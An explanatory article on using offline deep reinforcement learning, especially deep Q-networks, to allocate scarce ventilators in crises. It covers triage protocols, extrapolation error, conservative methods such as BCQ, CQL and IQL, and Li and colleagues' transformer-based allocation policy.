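# Training deep Q-networks on past patient data to allocate scarce care, and the risks of using them early in a crisis

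## Rationing care in a crisis and why past records are used

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Hospitals in rich countries usually have enough ventilators, but a pandemic can cause a shortage within weeks, and then someone has to decide which patients get one. One proposal is to let a deep Q-network advise on the decision. This neural network learns from stored hospital records to estimate how much good each available choice will do over the following days, and picks the choice with the highest estimate.

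*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York City hospital system that owned 263 ventilators before COVID-19. In the spring surge of 2020, it put 2,365 adults on ventilators for a total of 24,138 patient-days, or about ten days each. Walsh and colleagues treat 250 machines in use as the point where rationing would have to begin, and the actual peak was close to 350. The system found extra machines and avoided formal rationing. If it had needed to ration, the length of time each patient used a ventilator would have mattered as much as the number of machines, because a ventilator given to one patient on Monday would have been unavailable to everyone who arrived that week. Shortages were worse in parts of Italy. According to *Systemising triage*, a review of COVID-19 guidelines, more than ten people competed for each intensive-care bed in some regions, and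 doctors began choosing between them before anyone had drafted a protocol.

### Crisis standards of care and the allocation protocols

Crisis standards of care are official guidance for providing medical care when a disaster makes normal standards impossible. The Alaska Department of Health and Social Services (2021) said the state would activate them only if a disaster overwhelmed hospitals across a wide area and nobody could bring in more space, supplies or staff in time. Many state plans include an allocation protocol, a written rule for who gets a scarce resource.

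The simplest protocol is a lottery, which gives everyone who needs a ventilator the same chance of getting one, however likely they are to survive. A youngest-first rule is nearly as simple, but US states have mostly used age only to break ties.

Most triage protocols start from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which doctors first developed for sepsis. It is the sum of grades for failure in six organ systems and runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, as Walsh and colleagues describe them, a new patient with a score of 7 or less has high priority and one with 8 to 11 has intermediate priority. Anyone above 11 gets a ventilator only if some are left over. The triage team scores each patient again on day 2, on day 5 and every two days after that, and can take the ventilator away.

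A multiprinciple protocol considers chronic illness as well as the SOFA score. In a version that a Maryland group published in 2019, patients get between 1 point for the lowest SOFA scores and 4 for the highest, plus another 4 if they have a severe long-term condition such as metastatic cancer. Patients with the lowest totals get care first, and younger age groups win ties. A patient with metastatic cancer and a SOFA score of 5 therefore gets 5 points and ranks behind a patient with no chronic illness and a SOFA score of 15, who gets 4. New York's rule would put the cancer patient in the top priority group and the other patient in the bottom one.

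Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidelines for adults in only 26 states. Fifteen recommended the SOFA score. Eleven excluded some patients outright, such as those with severe dementia or end-stage organ disease, while three advised against blanket exclusions. Six used age to break ties, and five used order of arrival. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Idaho broke ties in favor of children, then women at least 28 weeks pregnant, then younger adults, then people whose work was vital to the crisis response, and used a lottery if a tie remained.

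These differences change who gets a ventilator. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six American protocols, some written by states and some by hospitals or medical bodies, to nine hypothetical patients in a hypothetical hospital with three available ventilators. No two protocols produced the same allocation. A 57-year-old man with late-stage multiple sclerosis and a SOFA score of only 2 got a ventilator under New York's rules, but a Florida hospital system's protocol excluded him because of his medical history.

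The rules have also changed under legal pressure. The US health department's civil rights office asked several states to revise plans that could discriminate by age or disability. *No protocol and no liability*, a state-by-state survey, lists Alabama among the states the office reviewed over alleged age cut-offs and discrimination against people with intellectual disabilities.

### How little evidence the protocols have

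None of the 26 guidelines discussed whether it had been validated. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* that the official guidelines "have never been used in practice". Clinicians, policy makers and ethicists had written them from expert opinion, so nobody knew how well they directed ventilators to the people most likely to benefit. They added that it would be unethical to run a prospective study, which would mean withholding ventilators by rule and counting the deaths.

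Researchers can still apply the rules to past records of patients who all received a ventilator. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guideline and a framework by the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo to 40,439 intensive-care admissions. New York's rule put 9% of admissions in the lowest priority group and White and Lo's put 4%, but only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both. Among the patients ranked last, 39% under New York's rule and 56% under White and Lo's left hospital alive. A hospital following either rule would have turned away many people whom a ventilator saved.

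Formal triage has hardly been used since Grand-Clément and colleagues wrote. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a US government review, found that nine states declared crisis standards and almost every state had crisis conditions, yet triage of critical care was "never systematically required". *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a National Academy of Medicine paper, looked at Arizona and New Mexico, where state declarations allowed hospitals to triage ventilators but apparently none did.

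The clearest exception is Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage, the state's largest hospital. KTOO's *How Alaska’s largest hospital reached its tipping point* reported that its triage team first worked on 11 September 2021. The team used a formula that favoured the patients most likely to recover. Four patients needed continuous dialysis, and the hospital had staff and equipment for two. One of the two who went without died, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska reports five new COVID-19 deaths and 2000 infections* (2021), and the other survived but moved to palliative care. In another case the hospital had to choose which patient to intubate because intensive care was short of beds. Formal triage has therefore happened, but mostly for something other than ventilators and for far too few patients to tell whether the formula saved lives.

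### The case for learning from records

Unlike the protocols, hospital records include a known outcome for each of thousands of patients. Researchers can use them without experimenting on anyone. Walsh and colleagues point to a further advantage of records from a period when hospitals were under strain but still had enough ventilators. Because everyone who needed a ventilator received one, researchers can see what happened to the patients a protocol would have refused.

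A policy trained on past records is also ready when a crisis starts. An earlier study by Walsh and other colleagues, *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023), estimated that a hospital system in the city would have been rationing for about 15 days from 31 March 2020, with 674 patients on ventilators in that time. If a typical patient needs a ventilator for ten days, a hospital that begins learning on the first day will not know how most of its early decisions turned out until the crisis is two-thirds over.

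Allocating ventilators is also a repeated decision, because patients improve, deteriorate, arrive and leave. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network on records from Northwestern Medicine. They object that existing protocols give each patient a fixed priority score, regardless of how severe the shortage is or who else is waiting. This is slightly overstated, since some protocols rescore patients every few days and any ranking lets more people through when there are more machines. But a score calculated for one patient at a time cannot take account of the others. It cannot, for example, put one patient first on the grounds that they will free the ventilator by tomorrow and another patient can wait until then.

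The first reason for doubt is that these records mostly describe care that was not rationed. They show what happens to patients who get a ventilator, but very little about what happens to similar patients who need one and are refused. A triage policy has to account for both.

Some hospitals do ration care in ordinary times, but their records are hard to learn from because staff often decide without a written rule. In a Brazilian survey, *Refusal of beds and triage of patients admitted to intensive care units*, about half of the respondents said their unit had no triage protocol. Doctors in those units went by severity, prognosis or other considerations. Even at Providence, doctors once chose who would get the last intensive-care bed in a middle-of-the-night discussion, according to The Press Democrat's *In Alaska’s COVID crisis, doctors must decide who lives and who dies*. The patient who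 had to wait died. A database might record what happened to both patients but not why the doctors chose as they did.

### Two patients and one ventilator

Deep Q-networks are a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The terms used in reinforcement learning are easiest to learn from a small example, given here with invented numbers.

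A hospital has one free ventilator and two patients. Patient A will die today without it, but has a 50% chance of survival with it and will need it for only one day. Patient B has an 80% chance of survival with the ventilator but will need it for ten days. B could instead wait on an oxygen mask, with a 75% chance of being alive and no worse off tomorrow.

The *state* is everything the decision-maker knows now, here the condition of both patients and the fact that the ventilator is free. In a real hospital it would include every patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other illnesses. The *action* is the choice of who gets the ventilator today. The *transition* is the step to tomorrow's state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. If A gets the ventilator today, it is free again tomorrow, and B has a 75% chance of being alive to use it. The *reward* is the number the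 system is designed to maximize over time, here 1 for each patient who survives and 0 for each who dies.

A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. "Ventilate the patient with the best chance of survival" is a policy, and under it B gets the ventilator. The *behaviour policy* is whatever rule or habit produced the decisions in the stored data. In a hospital with plenty of machines, that policy would have been to ventilate both A and B at once.

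The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, give the standard definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the action the policy takes there. E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Lives saved tomorrow should count as much as lives saved today, so we set γ = 1.

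If B gets the ventilator, A dies and B survives with probability 0.8, so the Q-value is 0.8. If A gets it, the expected reward from A is 0.5, and there is a 0.75 probability that B is still waiting tomorrow and the ventilator is free. Giving it to B would then be worth 0.8, so the Q-value of treating A first is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.1. Treating A first saves more lives on average, although ranking the patients by survival chance alone would put B first.

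### Learning with and without new patients

The calculation was easy because the probabilities were given. In practice, the computer has to learn from examples, so it needs a source of them.

In *on-policy* training, the system learns about a policy from the decisions that policy makes. For triage, this would mean allocating real ventilators, observing who died, adjusting the policy and trying again, which nobody proposes. In *off-policy* training, the system learns about one policy from decisions made under another, such as doctors' past decisions, and new data may still come in. *Offline* training is the strictest form of off-policy training because the set of records is fixed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare among the fields where it could turn large stores of data into decision-making tools. Most reinforcement learning for healthcare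 is already offline, according to the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which also warns that no offline method removes the need to ask why staff chose the recorded action.

As a middle course, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) suggests training a policy offline and then fine-tuning it with a small amount of new data once it is in use. Fine-tuning a policy for allocating scarce ventilators this way would bring back some of the experimenting on patients that offline training was meant to avoid.

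A policy trained offline can go wrong because it acts differently from the people who produced the data, a problem called *policy-induced shift*. *POLAR* (2025), a paper on learning treatment rules from medical records, describes it as a learned policy reaching states or choosing actions unlike those in its training data. In the example, the better policy makes B wait. If the records come from a hospital where nobody like B ever waited, they contain no evidence for B's 75% chance of lasting until tomorrow, and the network has to extrapolate. If B's real chance is below 37.5%, giving the ventilator to B first saves more lives.

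*Crisis shift* occurs when the patients, treatment, demand or measurements no longer match those in the records. It can ruin a policy even if the records once covered every choice well. Suppose a new disease keeps patients like A on the ventilator for twelve days instead of one, and B cannot last that long on a mask. Treating A first is now worth 0.5, while treating B first is still worth 0.8. A network trained on the old records would keep choosing A.

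## How a deep Q-network learns from stored data

A deep Q-network has no known probabilities to calculate from, so it starts with arbitrary estimates of the Q-values and corrects them against the stored records, a few at a time. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they applied it to seven video games. The pixels on the screen were the state, and changes in the score were the reward. Their network did better than earlier learning programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

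The network takes the state as input and outputs its current estimate of the Q-value of each possible action. Training repeats one small correction many thousands of times.

### One training step

Suppose a stored transition begins with patients A and B both needing the only free ventilator. Doctors gave it to A, who survived and was off it the next day. B was then still alive and waiting. The transition has four parts: the state s (both waiting), the action a (ventilate A), the reward r (1, because A survived) and the next state s′ (B waiting, ventilator free).

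The network's current estimate for ventilating A is, say, 0.9. For the next state it gives 0.7 for ventilating B and 0.6 for leaving B on the oxygen mask. The *target* is the value that this one transition suggests for the original action:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, because the policy will pick whichever has the highest estimate. With γ = 1, the target is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, which is 0.8 above the current estimate. The training program then moves the estimate part of the way:

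Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ y − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η is a small number, such as 0.1, which would raise the estimate from 0.9 to 0.98. If the patient's record ends with this transition, there is no next state, so the target is just r.

The target of 1.7 is well above the true value of 1.1 because A happened to live. In about half of such records, A dies and the target is lower. A small step size η lets the high and low targets average out, while a large one would make the estimate jump with every patient.

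A deep Q-network has no table in which to look up and change Q(s, a). It calculates every estimate from its weights, written θ, so the program has to change the weights:

θ ← θ + η [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The gradient ∇Q measures how strongly each weight affects this estimate, and the weights with the most effect change most. Each step reduces the squared gap between the estimate and the target. The network uses the same weights for every patient, so correcting one estimate also changes the others. These shared weights let the network give an estimate for a patient unlike any in the records. It will also give one for a treatment that no such patient ever received.

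### The replay buffer and the target network

Successive frames of a video game look almost the same, and so do successive hours of one patient's stay. A network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever it had just processed. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the latest million transitions in a replay buffer and drew 32 at random for each update. This mixes different situations and allows each transition to be used many times. In a game, the buffer keeps filling with the results of the network's latest choices, but with hospital records it holds the whole dataset from the start and nothing new is added.

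Another source of instability is that the target depends on the network's own estimates, so each change to the weights also moves the target. The usual solution is a *target network*, a copy of the network with weights θ⁻ that stay frozen for a set number of steps before the program copies the current weights across again. The target becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, credit the replay buffer and the target network with a dramatic improvement in performance. Their own paper deals with a fault that both leave in place.

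### Double Q-learning

Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to give too high a value. Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5 and the network estimates them at 0.6 and 0.4. The estimates are correct on average, but their maximum is 0.6.

van Hasselt and colleagues prove a general version. If m actions are equally good, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example C is 0.01 and m is 2, which gives exactly 0.1. The bias typically grows with the number of actions. If independent errors fall evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average excess is 0.033 with two equally good actions and 0.082 with ten. A network that chooses among a whole ward of waiting patients has many more actions than that.

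Double Q-learning uses one set of weights to pick the action and another to value it. The version for deep Q-networks, Double DQN, takes the target network as the second set:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set will, on average, correctly estimate the value of an action that the first overestimates. But the target network is an older copy of the same network, so the two networks' errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes Double DQN as a partial correction.

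Double DQN still helped a good deal on Atari. In the six games that van Hasselt and colleagues examined closely, the ordinary network's estimates were higher than the rewards its policy earned, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were more accurate, and its learning was more stable.

### When no new data arrive

When a deep Q-network learns by playing a video game, its overestimates tend to get corrected. The policy chooses the overrated action, the score is lower than predicted, and that transition goes into the replay buffer. This correction can't happen with a fixed set of records, because no new actions are tried and no new results are added.

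For example, staff in hospitals that are not rationing keep a patient on a ventilator while the patient still needs it. The best action in the records for such a patient is worth 0.5. Nobody in the records moved such a patient to an oxygen mask to free the machine. If they had, the patient's chance of survival would have been 0.2. The network's estimate for the mask is 0.9, because the only patients in its training data who went from a ventilator to a mask had already recovered.

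Suppose a stored transition leads into this state with no immediate reward, and γ = 0.95. The target should be 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, but because the maximum selects the mask, it is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The program moves its estimate for the earlier, ordinary action toward 0.855, and no later record corrects it.

The error then moves back through the patient's stay. One day earlier the target is 0.812 instead of 0.451, and the day before that it is 0.772 instead of 0.429. Discounting shrinks the gap slowly, so it is still about 0.23 ten days before the first target. The error can also change decisions in which staff have plenty of experience with every option. Suppose that on an earlier day doctors could choose between a treatment leading to this state and another treatment worth 0.6. The first is worth 0.475 at best, but the network estimates 0.855 because it overvalues a later action that nobody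 has tried. The policy therefore picks the first treatment over the better one, which many patients received.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this *extrapolation error*. Missing data are the most obvious cause, but the paper describes two others. If an action has only a few records and its outcome varies, those records can be misleading. For example, a treatment can look as if it always works when it was recorded for only three patients and all of them survived. Training also draws transitions in proportion to how common they are, so the network may fit rare situations badly even when data on them exist.

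The problem also occurs without neural networks. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that Q-learning with a plain table, run on a fixed dataset, converges to the right answer for an imaginary world where any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its arbitrary starting value in the table. A neural network replaces that starting value with an extrapolation from similar cases, which can be better or, as with the oxygen mask, badly wrong.

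Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, a relative of the deep Q-network for actions that vary continuously. In one, two programs learned from the same growing buffer, but only one chose the actions that filled it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, a program trained on a million transitions from an expert controller. It soon switched to actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. Intensive-care records probably most resemble the expert's data, since trained staff make broadly similar decisions and seldom depart from them on purpose.

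Deep Q-networks have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) collected ten million Atari transitions from one partly trained network and used them to train others. A standard deep Q-network trained on this fixed set did worse than the network that had produced the data. Earlier researchers had reported good results from fixed Atari data, but they used 50 million steps covering an agent's whole training history, including its first attempts. Hospitals do not have records of that kind, and creating them would expose patients to an untrained agent's mistakes.

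A high predicted value is therefore poor evidence that a policy is good. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) tested a related method in a simulated maze and found that predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and worse, while the policies earned little reward.

Double Q-learning does not solve this. In the oxygen-mask example, the older copy of the network might value the mask at 0.85 instead of 0.9, which would lower the target from 0.855 to 0.808, still far above 0.475. Both copies learned from the same patients, so they share a mistaken association between masks and recovery. Even a second network with unrelated errors would give an estimate that the data don't support. Double Q-learning reduces the bias that comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates, but it adds no information about what happens to patients taken off a ventilator early. *Safe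 Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025), a study of chemical reactor control, concludes that double Q-learning and target networks can reduce offline overestimation only slightly.

### Allowing only recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum. *Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) trains a second model, G, to estimate how likely staff were to take each action in a given state. In the version that Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues wrote for problems with a list of separate actions, the target is

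y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions with G(a′ | s′) / max G(· | s′) > c

An action qualifies if its probability is more than a fraction c of the probability of the most common action. With c = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with c = 1 it imitates the data. If G gives the oxygen mask a probability of 1% and continued ventilation 90%, the ratio is about 0.01. Any c above that ratio excludes the mask, and the target returns to 0.475. The same filter applies when the finished policy picks an action. The method also uses the Double DQN target, because taking the maximum over the qualifying actions still introduces the usual bias.

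On the Atari data, BCQ beat every other method tested. It matched or exceeded the policy that had produced the data, once that policy's deliberate random moves were removed. The researchers describe it as behaving like a robust form of imitation. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) applies BCQ to sepsis care, and estimates what clinicians would do for a patient from the records of the most similar patients.

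An estimated probability can be high, though, even when it is based on very few patients. If only three patients in the data resemble the present one, a treatment that one of them received has an estimated probability of a third and will pass most thresholds. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses counts instead of probabilities. ECMO is life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The data covered 78 children, with an average age under five and about 80 hours of records each.

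Every hour, the policy can raise, lower or leave alone each of four settings, such as blood flow through the machine. The reward combines changes in vital signs and blood tests with a score for brain injury. The program groups similar patient states and counts how often clinicians took each action in each group. Suppose that in one group they left a setting alone 70 times, raised it 27 times and lowered it 3 times, and that an action counts as common if they took it at least 10 times. The policy then lowers the setting with the recorded probability of 3%, and gives the other 97% to whichever of the two common actions has the higher Q-value. If no action reaches the threshold of 10, the policy copies the clinicians' frequencies.

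Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues compared this constrained method with unconstrained Q-learning, using decision trees rather than a neural network for both. The constrained policy differed from clinicians' choices 71% less than the unconstrained one, largely because the method is designed to fall back on what clinicians did. Its estimated value was 1.28 units higher than that of a policy that only imitated clinicians, but this estimate came from the same 78 children, so it cannot show that any child would have done better. The study does show that a policy can depart from imitation in a controlled way when data are very scarce.

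### Lowering the estimates for unrecorded actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps every action available but pushes down estimates that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. In its most common form, training minimizes

α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a_rec) − y)² ]

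The sum runs over all possible actions, a_rec is the action staff took, and E is the average over the stored data. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so making it smaller mainly lowers the highest estimates. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) pushes up the estimates for recorded actions. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the only two actions are the oxygen mask, with an estimated value of 0.9, and continued ventilation, at 0.5, and staff always continued ventilation. The penalty then pushes the mask's estimate down and ventilation's up with equal strength, about 0.6α each. The squared-error term resists the upward push because the records show what happened to patients who stayed on ventilation. The records contain no outcomes for the mask to counter the downward push, so its estimate keeps falling until it adds little to the sum.

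Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the value CQL predicts for a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This form of the guarantee covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action. The proof assumes, for simplicity, that every action has some chance of occurring in every recorded state. Records of unrationed care do not meet this condition, because patients who needed a ventilator were never refused one.

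*DeepEN* (2025), a system for tube feeding in intensive care, combines Double DQN with CQL because the double correction does not deal with unsupported actions. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses CQL rather than BCQ to set insulin doses because CQL can still generalize somewhat beyond the recorded choices. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applies CQL to steroid doses.

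The application closest to ventilator triage concerns donor livers, which are always scarce. In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a CQL model on US registry data covering 43,595 candidates, 26,790 transplanted livers and 16,272 unused ones. Each time a candidate's MELD score (the severity score that sets priority for livers) changed, the model chose whether to transplant, wait or take the candidate off the list. Its reward depended on changes in the score and on the final outcome.

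The researchers then tested the CQL model on patients they had held back from training. It avoided 73% of the donor-patient pairings that had failed within a year. It still gave a transplant to 93% of the patients whose real transplant had succeeded, and found a possible donor for 47% of those who had died waiting. A rule of transplanting anyone with a MELD score above 15 found donors for 91% of the patients who had died but avoided only 7% of the failed pairings. A conventional machine-learning model that predicted graft failure avoided 72% of the failed pairings, about the same as the CQL model. It gave transplants to fewer of the patients whose real transplant had succeeded (78%) but found donors for more of those who had died waiting (58.5%).

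These percentages measure the model's decisions rather than patient survival. Where the model chose a different donor, nobody knows how the transplant would have gone. This is especially true of the 461 livers it accepted that surgeons had discarded, because the registry has no recipient survival data for them. Melehy and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each organ and patient left the pool after a transplant. The simulation produced 7,382 transplants, compared with 5,334 in reality, so organs were easier to get than they had been for surgeons. The most reliable result is that, among transplants that took place, patients survived longer when the model would also have chosen the transplant than when it would have declined it.

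### Never asking about unrecorded actions

BCQ needs a model of what staff would do, and CQL has to compute estimates for unrecorded actions in order to lower them. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids both. It trains a separate network V(s) to estimate how much a state is worth if one takes one of the better actions in the data. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s) for a recorded action a, V minimizes the average of

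|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, so V is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, an action valued above V counts nine times as much as one valued below it, which pulls V upward. The result is called an *expectile*. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

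Suppose the ventilated patient's records contain two options, one worth 0.5 and one worth 0.3, and staff chose them equally often. Their average is 0.4. The expectile at τ = 0.9 is 0.48. IQL uses it in place of the maximum:

y = r + γ V(s′)

The target is then 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.456, slightly below the ideal 0.475. The program never looks up the 0.9 for the oxygen mask, so that value doesn't affect the target.

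The second network is needed because applying the expectile directly to the targets would favor any action that had once been followed by an unlikely recovery. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore use the expectile only to compare actions, and train the Q-network to average over good and bad outcomes as usual. To obtain a policy, they train another network to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), so that actions with estimated values above V(s) get more weight. When β is zero, this is plain imitation, and higher values of β favor the best recorded actions more strongly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve on past decisions without maximizing over actions the data don't support.

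### What caution costs

All three methods keep the policy near past practice, and for CQL the penalty for departing from it can be calculated. If a policy always chooses an action that staff chose with frequency p, the proof by Kumar and colleagues shows that CQL lowers the policy's predicted value by α(1/p − 1) at each step. The deduction is α if staff chose the action half the time, 9α at 10% and 99α at 1%. It is zero only if the policy chooses each action as often as staff did. Keeping a policy close to its data also keeps it close to the bad decisions in that data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse on two simulated robot tasks as the share of random actions in the data rose.

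IQL can learn to do little more than imitate clinicians. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, trained it on a public database of intensive-care patients with sepsis, where the policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy agreed with clinicians 69% of the time, and by its own Q-values its choices were worth 0.017 less than theirs. Wanjari then added a penalty for straying far from recorded cases. Agreement fell to 64%, and the policy's choices were now worth 0.014 more than the clinicians'. Wanjari describes the first policy as having collapsed into imitation, which is a little strong because it differed from the clinicians in almost a third of decisions. The second policy's gain is tiny and is estimated by the same model that is being tested.

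In triage, this caution can lead to deaths. If no patient like B had ever waited, it would steer the policy away from treating A first, the better choice in the example, only because that choice was untried. The methods cannot distinguish an untried action that would help from one that would kill, so they discourage both. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that too much conservatism makes useful actions hard to recover later, and they want policies that keep exploring once in use. Such exploration is reasonable for a robot, but when ventilators are scarce it faces the same objection as fine-tuning a policy in use.

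These methods protect only against policy-induced shift. They measure how familiar an action is from the old records, but cannot detect whether its consequences have since changed. Ni and colleagues point out that the standard case for offline learning assumes the policy will operate in the same process that generated the data, and they cite several studies in which policies became brittle when conditions changed.

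So none of the three methods would prevent the mistake in the earlier example, where a new disease made treating A first the worse choice. If treating A first is common in the old records, BCQ allows it, CQL does little to lower its estimated value, and IQL trains on it directly.

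## A deep Q-network for sharing ventilators: design and results

Li and colleagues trained their ventilator policy with Double DQN and used none of the three safeguards for offline data. Doctors first decide which patients need a ventilator. The policy's only task is to choose, once a day, which of those patients get one if there are too few.

An ordinary deep Q-network is difficult to use here because it needs a separate output for every joint action. Each bed in an intensive-care unit either has a ventilator or does not, so N beds allow 2^N joint actions. According to the appendix of an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* by Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), the network has room for 64 patients when there are 40 ventilators. An ordinary deep Q-network would need about 18 quintillion outputs for that many patients.

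### One row per patient

The network receives a table with one row for each patient. Each row holds 38 features, such as vital signs, the components of the SOFA score, age and chronic illnesses, plus a marker for whether the patient is already on a ventilator. In the version that considers fairness, every row also repeats eight running totals, which count how many Black, White, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator so far and how many in each group have received one.

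A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes the table. It handles each patient's row as a language model handles a word, and it uses a mechanism called attention to adjust its estimate for one patient based on all the others. Language models also need information about word order, but Li and colleagues left order information out, so the order in which patients are listed doesn't affect their estimates. If the researchers had joined all the rows into one long list of numbers, the network might have learned spurious rules about the patient in bed 1.

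For each patient i, the network outputs two Q-values, one for ventilating the patient and one for refusing. The value of a joint decision is their sum:

Q(s, a) = T₁(s, a₁) + T₂(s, a₂) + … + T_N(s, a_N)

Here aᵢ is 1 if patient i gets a ventilator and 0 otherwise, and Tᵢ is the matching output.

Suppose two ventilators are free and five new patients need one. The network gives these values, which are invented:

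| Patient | Ventilate | Refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

There are 32 ways to choose which of the five patients to ventilate, including all or none, and 16 of them use at most two machines. The program can find the best of these 16 without comparing them. Refusing everyone gives a total of −4.8, the sum of the "refuse" column, and ventilating a patient adds the difference in that patient's row. The best choice is therefore to ventilate the two patients with the largest differences, 1 and 5, for a total of −1.8. Patient 4 has a higher value on a ventilator than patient 5 but a smaller difference, so choosing 4 instead of 5 would give −1.9.

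With 64 patients, the network needs 128 outputs, and the program only has to sort a list. Training uses the update from the previous section, with sums over patients in place of single Q-values. The reward is one number for the whole unit, so the network has to learn from many different days how much each patient contributed to it.

To test whether this shortcut lowers survival, Li and colleagues compared the transformer with an ordinary deep Q-network in simulated units small enough for both. With room for 6 to 12 patients, survival rates were almost the same under both networks. With room for 16, survival was 84.6% with the transformer and 79.7% with the ordinary network. At 20, the ordinary network had more than a billion parameters and no longer fitted on one graphics processor. Both networks had the same number of training steps, so the ordinary one may have done worse only because it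 had so much more to learn. The comparison therefore shows that the sum works well in very small units, but not how close the policy comes to the best possible one with 64 patients. Li and colleagues say they have no mathematical bound on the error.

### What the sum leaves out

Attention lets a patient's two values depend on who else is in the unit, but not on what the policy decides for the others that day. Suppose two ventilators are free and two patients would each need one for ten days. Ventilating one patient leaves a machine for tomorrow's arrivals and ventilating both leaves none, so using the second ventilator harms future patients more than using the first. The sum misses this extra harm because the difference between each patient's two values is the same whatever is decided for the other. The allocation rule also hands out every free ventilator as long as anyone needs one, so it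 can never hold one back for a patient with better prospects who might arrive tomorrow.

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, studied the same kind of sum for combinations of treatments. For three treatments that a doctor can give or withhold, the sum needs six outputs instead of eight, and the difference grows quickly with more treatments. They prove that the sum is exact if the way the patient's state changes, the reward, and the policy each split into separate parts, one per treatment.

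Ventilator allocation only partly meets the first condition. A ventilated patient's progress does not depend on the other patients, but whether a new patient can take a bed depends on who is already in it. The policy cannot be split by patient, because whether patient 5 gets a ventilator depends on patients 1 and 4. A reward for fairness between groups cannot be split this way either, because it depends on totals across all patients.

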